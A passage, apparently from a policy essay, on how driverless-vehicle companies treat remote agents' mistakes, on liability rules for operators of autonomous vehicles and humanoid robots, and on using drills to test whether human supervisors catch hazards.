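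The driverless-vehicle companies respond differently to agents' mistakes, according to their letters to Markey. Waymo immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake until the agent has had remedial training. May Mobility counsels the agent and dismisses people for repeated or sufficiently severe errors. Aurora investigates the cause and may change its tools or procedures, and it forbids retaliation against employees who report fatigue. Retraining someone after a serious mistake is reasonable, but agents who lose their certification over every mistake may be slower to report near misses, and the company needs those reports to find out whether its factor of ten is real.

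The law can at least spare injured people from relying on the operator for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *The regulation of consumer robotics*, 2026), lets people claim from the maker of a defective product, including its software, without proving negligence. The directive doesn't protect the operator's job. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised that remote drivers shouldn't be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. A similar rule for operators of humanoids should also cover late alarms and shifts with too many robots to supervise.

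Human oversight seems to be a real safeguard against slow hazards but nearly worthless against fast ones. A maker can keep supervisors on duty for every hazard but claim credit in the safety case only for those that supervisors have handled successfully in drills. The same drills would help settle who is to blame after an accident. If rested, trained supervisors missed a hazard in one in three drills, the maker knew that somebody would eventually miss it in a customer's home.
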